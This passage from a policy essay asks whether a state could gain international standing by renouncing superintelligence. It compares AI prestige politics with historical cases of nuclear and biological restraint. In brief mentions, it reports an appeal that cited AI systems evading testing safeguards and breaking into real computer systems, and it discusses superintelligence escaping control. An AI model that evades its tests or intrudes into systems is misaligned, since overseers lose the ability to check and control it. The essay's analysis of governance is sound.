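The pressure grew in May 1995, when the NPT conference adopted principles proposed by South Africa that called for a complete test ban by 1996 and the "utmost restraint" until then. China tested a warhead three days after the conference ended and another that August, and Japan froze most of its grant aid in response. France, which had resumed testing, stopped for good in January 1996, leaving China as the only country still testing. China held its last declared test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. It signed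 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

In *Social States*, Johnston argues that signing the treaty risked freezing China's disadvantage in warhead design, and that nobody had offered China a reward or threatened a penalty large enough to make up for that. The Chinese specialists he spoke to said China signed out of concern for its image. Most developing countries and the other major powers wanted the treaty, so China would have looked irresponsible to both groups if it had stayed out.

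China's behaviour during the talks fits this explanation fairly well. It bargained hard, asking for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and for tight limits on inspections. But it dropped or softened its demands as the deadline approached and fewer other holdouts remained. China was unlikely to win much praise for joining, since four other nuclear powers were joining too, but it would have taken the blame for wrecking the treaty almost alone.

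In August 1996, India blocked the treaty in Geneva, and supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly to get around India's objection. China could have stayed out too and let India take the blame, but it voted for the treaty and signed it.

India's refusal also supports the main objection to Johnston's reading, which is that China gave up very little. The treaty comes into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and China, along with Britain and Russia, had insisted on a rule that made India's membership necessary. So when China signed, it had good reason to think the treaty might never become fully binding. China still has not ratified the treaty.

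China also began its moratorium only after finishing the tests it most wanted. Its last series seems to have been used to develop smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles. The ban did not limit the number of warheads either, and China has since expanded its arsenal to more than 600.

The treaty also had military advantages for China. It would make it harder for the United States and Russia to develop new types of warhead, and it would stop India, a neighbouring rival that had tested only once, from developing a reliable hydrogen bomb. A government concerned only with security could have accepted the treaty for these reasons, particularly if its scientists had already collected the data they needed.

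Johnston's case is weaker because the minutes of the leadership's discussions are not public. Interviews with diplomats and arms control specialists may exaggerate the importance of image, because they had to face foreign criticism, and people at the weapons laboratories may have remembered the decision differently. Most likely, China's leaders decided how many tests they needed and then let concern for their image determine how long they could continue testing. Image would still have influenced the decision, since weapons scientists almost always want more tests.

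China's restraint has lasted much longer than Gorbachev's moratorium, even though the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. But China's rival, the United States, has not tested since 1992 either. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a small secret test in June 2020, which Beijing denied. If the accusation is true, China was protecting its image without keeping its promise not to test.

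### What the three governments kept

None of the three governments risked its place among the great powers. Each kept its nuclear arsenal and its veto in the UN Security Council, and other states did not treat it as a great power because of the weapons it gave up. The top rank of the United States, for example, did not depend on its anthrax. These cases therefore do not contradict Prosser.

These cases suggest that the more a state values a weapon, the more it needs its rivals to show the same restraint. Nixon could give up biological weapons unilaterally because his advisers thought they were of little use even if the Soviet Union had them, and later evidence that Moscow was cheating did not lead Washington to rebuild its stocks. Nuclear tests mattered more. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests unilaterally for about eighteen months, while China waited until the other four recognised nuclear powers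 had stopped. The 1987 missile treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of violating it.

Reciprocity helps only if each side can see what the other is doing. Instruments can detect most nuclear explosions from far away, and under the missile treaty inspectors watched the destruction of missiles and visited bases. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in violation of it for twenty years. Concern for standing gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to sign the convention and an equally strong reason to lie about their compliance once they had decided to break it.

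## AI leadership as a mark of national prestige

Nixon could give up anthrax without lowering his country's standing, but governments now cite their position in AI as proof of their country's standing. A government that held back from the most advanced systems might lose standing as well as money and military power. How much standing it would lose depends on whether leaders care about standing itself or only about what comes with it.

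### Claims to first place

American officials of both parties say that their country must lead in AI. In January 2025, Vice President Harris called it "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI", citing the public interest, competitive advantage and national security (*Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, 2025). That July, three of President Trump's senior officials wrote in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country was in a race for "global dominance". They argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

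These are practical reasons, but the same officials also wanted American AI to be the "gold standard" worldwide. In the web version of *America's AI Action Plan*, they called for uses of AI "that the world wants to emulate". Wanting to be imitated is close to wanting prestige, although countries that imitate American uses of AI will probably also buy American products.

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that on AI "we're leading now over China by a lot and everyone else", The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported. He also called America's economy "the envy of the world" and its technology "second to none", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*. Pierre Trudeau had claimed at the same assembly in 1978 that Canada was first in giving up nuclear arms.

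### A new name for the same technology

In that speech Trump also announced that his government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A week later he signed an order requiring federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), but it gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress.

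The order is unusually good evidence of a wish for prestige because a new name doesn't improve computers or strengthen an army. Trump's reasons were also about the technology's image. He argued that "artificial" made it sound fake and told the UN that the new name "sounds much better", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He hoped other countries would adopt the new name.

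It is less clear whose admiration Trump wanted. Before signing the order, he asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The poll suggests he wanted to impress Americans. He has also renamed a gulf and the Department of Defense, so the order may reflect his liking for new names more than how American officials in general see AI.

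The new name has not caught on everywhere. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on several departments' websites. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Even the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announced the change, appeared on a page whose menu of top priorities began with "Lead the World in AI", ahead of the economy and national security.

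The order also makes restraint harder to discuss, because it applies the term "superintelligence" to every system that meets the legal definition of AI, rather than only to AI far beyond the best human experts. In the official vocabulary, Senator Bernie Sanders's December 2026 call for a ban on superintelligence would have covered chatbots, which he was not proposing to ban. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, wants to reserve the term for models that far surpass the best human experts or are close to doing so.

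### China and the shock of DeepSeek

China set a target rank in AI earlier than most countries. In 2017 its State Council, the national cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recent documents give more space to using AI than to coming first. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should be self-reliant in AI, a goal that owes much to American restrictions on chip sales to China. But in his 2026 New Year address to the nation, he included AI among the past year's national achievements, praising Chinese models for "competing in a race to the top".

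The strongest display of pride in China came from outside the government. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Feng Ji, who had produced a hugely successful Chinese video game, wrote that DeepSeek's achievement might change the nation's destiny. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that Chinese AI could not follow others forever, and that giving technology away earned a company respect. In February 2025 Xi invited him and other entrepreneurs to a televised meeting.

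Americans also treated the company's product as a national achievement for its home country. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957, according to The Hill. Andreessen invests in American AI companies, which stood to gain if Washington believed it was in a race. The more immediate shock was to the stock market, where Nvidia, which makes most of the expensive chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in value in a day because investors doubted that AI companies would need as many of them as they had assumed.

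The episode shows that people can take national pride in AI that their government didn't build. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes, so a government could claim the credit and also decide to stop. With AI, a government may share in the prestige without choosing to seek it, and would have to restrain private companies to give it up.

### Home-grown models

Countries that cannot expect to lead in AI have aimed for lower ranks. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wants his country to be one of the top three AI powers. In August 2025 his government chose five teams to compete for state support in building a "sovereign" Korean model. The following January it eliminated two, including a subsidiary of Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver's model had failed an originality test because it used a component from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models.

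That decision is hard to explain with fear of dependence alone. Alibaba had published the component for anyone to download, so the company could not have taken it back. The Korean government may have wanted its engineers to learn to build every part themselves, which would help if foreign companies stopped publishing their models. But national pride would also lead a government to insist that a Korean model contain nothing Chinese.

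Other governments have promoted national models. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, urged television viewers in February 2025 to download the French company Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The United Arab Emirates, which appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, has paid for a series of models called Falcon. Swiss universities released a model called Apertus in September 2025 and stressed that its data and methods were open, a different claim to distinction from having the most capable model.

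Kazakhstan advertises both its progress in AI and its nuclear restraint. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev created a ministry of artificial intelligence in September 2025 and declared 2026 the year of digitalisation and AI. *Казахстан вошел в топ-25 электронных правительств мира* (2026) ("Kazakhstan has entered the world's top 25 e-governments"), a report in the newspaper Время that draws on the prime minister's website, presents the results under headings such as "global recognition". It lists Kazakhstan's 24th place in a UN ranking of online government and the Alem.Cloud supercomputer's 104th place in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

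Alem.Cloud is real but modest. It has 64 servers, each probably with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would make 512 in total. The American company xAI was running about 100,000 chips at a single site in 2024. The report gives Alem.Cloud's power as 2 exaflops, or two billion billion calculations a second, which would place it at or near the top of the TOP500 if measured by that list's test. The figure probably counts the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, which the chips do much faster than the high-precision arithmetic the TOP500 test requires.

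Tokayev said in a Republic Day speech that Kazakhstan had a second supercomputer running by October 2026 and a third on the way (quoted in Озмитель, 2026, *Уже третий суперкомпьютер планируют запустить в Казахстане*, "Kazakhstan plans to launch a third supercomputer"). He said the aim was "a digital, in other words progressive, state". Sagan thought governments acquired national airlines for much the same reason.

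A place in the rankings also helps advertise a country that is competing for investors. Kazakhstan is planning a one-gigawatt complex of data centres at Ekibastuz and expects to attract more than $10 billion in investment. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, describes a strategy that starts with energy and computing and builds from there, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s AI Strategy* (2026).

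### Who keeps the score

No single event shows everyone that a country has become an AI power, the way a nuclear test shows that it has nuclear weapons. Rankings partly fill that gap, because each government knows that the others have seen the same list.

National indexes combine many measures, such as research papers, investment, notable models and skilled workers, into one score for each country. The best known are the Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise, and the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, from Stanford University. A country's rank depends heavily on how much weight each measure gets. In this example, with invented scores out of 100, two countries swap places when only the weights change.

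| | Top models | Research | Use per person | Score if weights are 50, 30 and 20 percent | Score if weights are 10, 20 and 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 90 | 80 | 30 | 75 | 46 |
| Small country | 20 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 73 |

Governments can therefore look for rankings that are favourable to them. At Davos in January 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, objected to an International Monetary Fund assessment that put India in a second group of AI countries, saying that Stanford ranked it third. Stanford's headline ranking favours countries with a lot of AI activity in total, which helps India with its 1.4 billion people, while the IMF assesses how ready an economy is to use AI. Vaishnaw's complaint was about the group India had been put in, rather than which measure would be more relevant to an investor.

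AI leaderboards rank models, but newspapers report the companies' places as a contest between the United States and China. On LMArena, one of the most popular leaderboards, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models using millions of these votes. First place may last only a few weeks, whereas a country that tested a bomb in 1964 is still a nuclear power. A country that wants prestige from AI therefore needs constant spending to keep its companies at the top, and a pause would show in the rankings within months.

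### The race to the Moon

American officials wrote in the Action Plan that the country and its allies had to win in AI "just like we won the space race". The comparison is also useful to historians, because the papers that explain the American decision to enter that race are now public.

Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Eight days later President John F. Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson, in a private memo, whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". On 8 May NASA head James Webb and defence secretary Robert McNamara recommended a Moon landing. They wrote that major successes in space brought national prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May. In November 1962, in a conversation he secretly recorded, he told Webb "I'm not that interested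 in space" and said that the reason for spending so much was to beat the Soviets.

The evidence that prestige motivated the Apollo programme is stronger than the evidence for such a motive in almost any decision to give up a weapon. Officials privately named prestige before the decision, admitted that the practical case was weak, and spent roughly $25 billion anyway. Later events are also consistent with a prestige motive. American astronauts stopped going to the Moon in December 1972, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975. The Soviet Union cancelled its own programme to land cosmonauts there and for years denied having had one, since coming second would have brought it little prestige.

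In public, politicians had often given a different reason. Gulf News' *The next space race is artificial intelligence* quotes Johnson's warning, made when he was Senate majority leader, that whoever won the space race would gain "control, total control, over the Earth". Rockets did have military uses, but landing on the Moon gave no country that control. Politicians can use security arguments to cover a desire for prestige, as well as the reverse.

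Voters were less keen on the project than their leaders were. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 58 percent of Americans opposed spending $40 billion to send a man to the Moon. Opinion on AI is also mixed. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, about four in five Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. About as many wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Many people evidently held both views, and the survey doesn't show whether those who wanted a lead were thinking of pride, jobs or defence.

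Lilach Gilady, a political scientist, argues in *The Price of Prestige* (2018) that states sometimes buy things because they are expensive, much as rich people buy luxury goods. On this view, a cheap Moon landing would have been less impressive. Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon (2018) compare the Moon programme with the huge fleets that China's Ming emperors sent across the Indian Ocean in the fifteenth century. They conclude that leading powers pay for such displays when they worry that others may not accept their leadership. Both arguments fit AI only partly. Data centres are expensive, but DeepSeek was admired for seeming cheap, and AI companies have paying customers, unlike the Moon programme.

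The White House has also likened the scope of an AI programme to that of the Manhattan Project, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration touts Genesis Mission to try and win the AI race* reported. Trump started the programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025 to use AI in government science, with an order that refers to "a race for global technology dominance" (Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025)). The Manhattan Project was meant to win a war, and because it built the first atomic bombs in secret, it could bring the United States no prestige until it had finished.

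Rivals may find it easier to cooperate when they are competing for prestige than when they are competing for a weapon. At the UN in September 1963, Kennedy proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together and asked why the first flight should be "a matter of national competition", as quoted in ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*. He had begun to worry about the cost, and leading a joint mission would have brought a different kind of admiration. But the Soviet government did not accept the offer, Kennedy was killed two months later, and Congress barred spending on a joint landing without its consent.

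### Is prestige only a pretext?

Sceptics can answer most of the prestige argument from governments' own documents. In his December 2025 order on national AI policy, Trump presents AI leadership as a means to other goals, because it "will promote United States national and economic security and dominance across many domains" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He has also said that whoever wins the AI race will have a decisive global advantage (Innocent, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, 2026). Owen Tedford, an analyst quoted by The Hill, gave a more practical reason to lead, since a country that relies on foreign AI may lose access to it in a crisis. On the sceptics' view, officials talk about winning because voters find a race easier to understand than supply chains.

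Prestige, security and profit mostly recommend the same policies, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they conflict.

| Choice | If rank matters most | If security or money matters most | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model or widest use | Pay for the best model | Pay for whatever helps the economy or the armed forces | Both; China's 2025 plan sets targets for use |
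| Home-grown or foreign | Build at home even if a foreign model is better and safe to use | Use the foreign model | South Korea rejected a model with a freely available Chinese part |
| Sell to a rival or keep the lead | Keep the lead | Sell if profit matters most; refuse if security does | In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China |
| Publicise or hide a lead | Publicise it | Hide it if surprise is useful; publicise it to attract customers or deter enemies | Trump announced it at the UN |

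The first row is the most informative for the economy. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained lasting economic power from technologies such as electricity by spreading them widely, and much less by inventing them first. If so, a government that wanted only growth would worry more about training engineers and helping ordinary firms use AI than about whose model was best. The Action Plan partly agrees, describing slow adoption rather than a shortage of models as the bottleneck, but it also says that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". That could reflect a wish for first place, or a belief that the best system will bring a military advantage or help to build the next one faster than rivals can catch up.

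Trump's decision to allow the chip sales counts against the idea that rank matters most, because China could use the chips to narrow the gap. The sales would earn money for Nvidia and the US government, which was to take a quarter of the revenue. Supporters also argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Neither reason would have much appeal to a president who cared above all about staying ahead.

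Private papers could settle the question for AI, as they did for the Moon, but governments will probably keep the important ones secret for years. For now, the renaming order and South Korea's originality test are the best signs that rank matters for its own sake, though both are minor next to the spending on data centres. Prestige probably adds to motives that would be strong without it. Joslyn Barnhart takes prestige seriously as one influence among several in a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI on how states compete over emerging technologies.

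Talk of winning can have effects even if leaders don't mean it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and rival governments to speed up. Such talk also makes slowing down more embarrassing. In Renshon's experiment, fear of losing status made people keep investing in a failing course of action. A president who has told the UN that his country is far ahead has also made it easy for opponents to describe any pause as giving up that lead.

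## Could restraint on superintelligence bring a state comparable standing?

No government has renounced superintelligence, so there is no case to study. The claim that renouncing it would raise a state's standing depends on four premises.

1. A state that could build superintelligence declines to.
2. Other governments can see that it has declined, and can check.
3. An audience the state cares about admires it for this.
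4. The admiration, together with any other rewards, outweighs the rank and security that the state gives up.

Most of these conditions are harder to meet for AI than for nuclear weapons. The exception may be how much a state has to give up, because its government might conclude that nobody could control a superintelligent system and that having one would bring no advantage.

### Who has something to give up

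Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expected the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

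Restraint would therefore require some countries to give up much more than others. The United States or China would forgo a system that its companies might soon build. Britain, France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates would forgo one that they might build later, if they could get enough chips, money and researchers. Most other governments would give up about as little by promising not to build superintelligence as a country with no nuclear industry gives up by joining the nuclear ban.

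A few governments that can't build superintelligence themselves could still make a real sacrifice. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling to anyone who supplied a superintelligence project, the country would lose export income and probably anger Washington. That would come closer to renunciation than signing a declaration would.

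Washington would have to restrain private companies, and some of their executives might welcome it. People linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). If the companies paused on their own, they would get most of the admiration, rather than Washington.

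More countries may eventually be able to build superintelligence, and so have something to give up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that improved algorithms will, in the long run, make it possible to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A middle power's promise not to build it would then mean more, but other governments would find it harder to check that the promise was being kept.

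### A threshold nobody can see

An inspector can count warheads, weigh their uranium and compare the total with production records, which is roughly what South Africa's auditor did. A state that stops short of superintelligence has nothing to dismantle, so it has to show that it isn't building something nobody has built before and for which no agreed test exists. If its companies stop releasing better models, they may have stopped making them or may be using them in secret.

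The official vocabulary adds to the confusion. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to refer to all AI as "super intelligence". A joint statement renouncing "super intelligence" would therefore first have to specify which AI it did not cover.

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of definition by limiting the number of calculations developers use to train a model, which can be measured. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². They set the limits low because, they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The draft also forbids anyone to keep computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

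Some arithmetic shows why they chose 16. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. To reach the banned level, 16 of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

They would reach the level that requires approval in about a week. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore easily break the approval rules but would need patience to break the ban.

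The limit would also allow more capable models over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, which is close to some estimates of past progress, then after four years a permitted run would produce a model that takes 81 times as many calculations today. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on algorithms too, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. But a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a building full of chips, because it may exist only in a few people's heads.

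Legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That seems right for procedures, such as whether a company tested a model before using it, but confirming that a company followed its procedures does not show that its country gave anything up.

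A state could instead show its restraint by making sacrifices. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its lead in AI. It draws on the theory of costly signals, which are acts that would require too great a sacrifice from a government planning to cheat. AI offers examples of four kinds of costly signal.

- A government ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
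- It sinks costs when it spends money it can't recover, for example on equipment for inspectors.
- It pays in instalments when it accepts a continuing expense, such as keeping those inspectors in its data centres for years.
- It incurs reducible costs when it pays at the start but can recover some of the money later, for example by building a monitored data centre that it can rent out for permitted work.

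Such signals mainly affect a state's reputation, but they could also provide the clear public event that prestige depends on. The closest equivalent to dismantling a last warhead would probably be a ceremony to mark foreign inspectors starting work in the country's largest data centre.

### Standing through AI safety

Britain was the first country to seek standing through AI safety. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he wanted to make the country "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". That November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain also created a national AI safety institute, which has tested leading companies' models before release.

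The institute gives Britain expertise that great powers and large companies want to use, somewhat as peace diplomacy does for Norway. But Britain gave up nothing to get that expertise, and the institute can test new frontier models only if someone keeps building them.

Washington's interest in AI safety faded after the American election of 2024. The later summits, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, did not have "safety" in their titles. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's final statement. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute the same month, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own in June. A government that had given something up in 2023 to impress Washington would have gained little from it by 2025.

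Campaigners outside government then asked for much more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures, but governments did not. More than 60 civil society groups and experts have since asked for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

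By September 2026 AI safety was again a subject leaders wanted to be associated with. At that month's UN General Assembly, 135 of them raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Norway and Finland led a joint appeal, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed by 21 September, including Kazakhstan's Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa. Sweden had not signed by then, but the appeal remained open for signature.

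The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and talks on an international institution that could meet when AI crossed "capability thresholds". None promised to stop building anything. Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed less than a year after leaving the landmine ban. A government can evidently want to be a good international citizen on one subject while putting security first on another, particularly when good citizenship requires little sacrifice.

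On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later Macron put the totals at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The developers promised external testing "where appropriate" and ways to shut down their models, including during training. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

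Competition for credit continued that month. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) ("International AI security"). On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. There, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

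| Initiative | What it asks for | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cooperation on understanding the risks | Neither the United States nor China |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until development is safe and has public support | Governments; individuals signed it |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Testing, incident reports and talks on an institution | The United States, China, Britain, France and Sweden, as of 21 September |
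| Paris Call, November 2026 | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

Only one initiative in the table asks for superintelligence to be forgone, and no government backs it. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the aim was "not to stop innovation" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). So governments have shown that they admire responsible development, or at least want others to admire them for it. A state that renounced superintelligence would go well beyond what they are asking of one another. They might see it as a pioneer, or think it had misunderstood what they wanted.

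Campaigners are a more promising audience. Aguirre (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' speeches but said practical solutions were needed. Voters may be receptive too. In a poll the institute published with the October 2025 statement, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. But the 2025 Gallup survey found that most Americans also want their country to stay ahead in AI. A president who wanted to please both majorities would try to stay ahead while promising to be careful, roughly as American presidents have done.

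### Is the prize worth having?

Leaders who think superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else won't give it up to be admired. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites strategists who believe that a country with a monopoly on powerful AI might overcome nuclear deterrence and so gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get what it wanted from other states indefinitely. If they are right, admiration for a state that abstained would be worth little once another state had superintelligence.

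Scher and colleagues, by contrast, start from the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. A state that believed this would lose nothing by holding back and would not need the prospect of admiration to do so. Nixon was in a similar position when he gave up biological weapons, because his advisers saw almost no use for them.

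Most leaders are probably unsure. An example with invented numbers shows how much standing could matter to them. Suppose that a superintelligence its owner can control is worth 100 points to a state, that losing control of one costs it 200, and that going without is worth 0. If p is the probability of losing control, building it is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 100 − 300p.

The value of 100 − 300p falls below zero when p is more than a third. If restraint also brings the state standing worth 10 points, the state holds back when that value is less than 10, which happens when p is more than 30 percent. The table also includes a case in which losing control subtracts 1,000 points.

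| Cost of losing control | Risk above which the state holds back, without standing | With standing worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 8.2% |

In this example, standing changes the decision only for leaders whose risk estimate falls in a narrow gap. What they think is at stake matters far more. Scher and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent. A leader who used that range for p would build the system in the top row and hold back in the bottom one. The gap would be wider for a leader who cared strongly about being remembered as the person who stopped.

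The example also assumes that nobody else builds the system. If a rival will build one anyway, and is just as likely to lose control of it, a state that holds back still faces the danger. Admiration alone then has to make up for the state's loss of rank and security.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that China would not stand by while the United States built a superintelligence that might dominate China or escape control. It describes a standoff like nuclear deterrence, in which a state that rushed ahead could expect others to sabotage its project. Restraint would then have security benefits as well as risks. It would also be hard to attribute to a wish for standing, since a government that held back for fear of sabotage would have good reason to say it was acting for humanity.

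Writers on AI agreements have paid little attention to this motive. Scher and colleagues suggest getting other countries to join through security, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. Joslyn Barnhart's 2022 report discusses prestige directly, but mostly as a reason states compete for new technologies. Neglecting this motive may be a mistake, because other governments give up almost nothing by offering admiration, even though it would do little to persuade a government that badly wants superintelligence.

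### Keeping ordinary AI

The sacrifice would be smaller if a state could give up superintelligence and keep the rest of AI. The NPT similarly promised non-nuclear states access to civilian reactors. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, countries could keep using existing AI, and those that joined could get access to computing for permitted purposes. A government could still take pride in its AI doctors, robots and scientific discoveries, much as South Africa's foreign ministry hoped to take pride in a nuclear industry without a bomb.

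Ordinary AI is harder to separate from the forbidden kind than a reactor is from a bomb. When Sweden switched to light-water reactors, its power programme stopped being an easy source of plutonium for weapons. AI has no equivalent yet, because the chips that run today's models can also train new ones. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips will tell the two uses apart, but expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Existing models also help researchers develop better ones, whereas a power reactor can't help anyone design a bomb.

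The permitted AI would also be less impressive than the name suggests. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times the proposed limit. Countries could keep their existing powerful models, but for a long time most new ones would be weaker, and the competition for the top of the leaderboards would stop.

Countries ahead in AI would see restraint differently from those behind. China worried that the nuclear test ban would freeze its disadvantage in warhead design. A cap on AI training would be worse for the leading country, because others could catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". An American president would have to persuade voters that leading the world to a safe limit was better than having the most capable AI.

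### Fourteen years or one

Sweden's open debate about the bomb lasted about 14 years, which gave opponents time to organise and public opinion time to turn. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All of the update's authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such AI could then speed up work on superintelligence.

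Even the landmine ban's schedule would be too slow to meet Guterres's November 2027 deadline for a framework. Governments signed the ban 14 months after Canada's invitation, and it came into force 15 months later. If governments had started on the same schedule in Bridgetown, they would sign a treaty in January 2028, and it would come into force in April 2029.

The forecast could be wrong by years, but a norm that makes restraint admirable usually grows slowly. A single leader can act much faster. Nixon, for example, announced the end of the American biological weapons programme seven months after his defence secretary asked for a review. A government that renounced superintelligence in 2027 would therefore have to act before most of the admiration existed and hope it came later.

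### A middle power renounces alone

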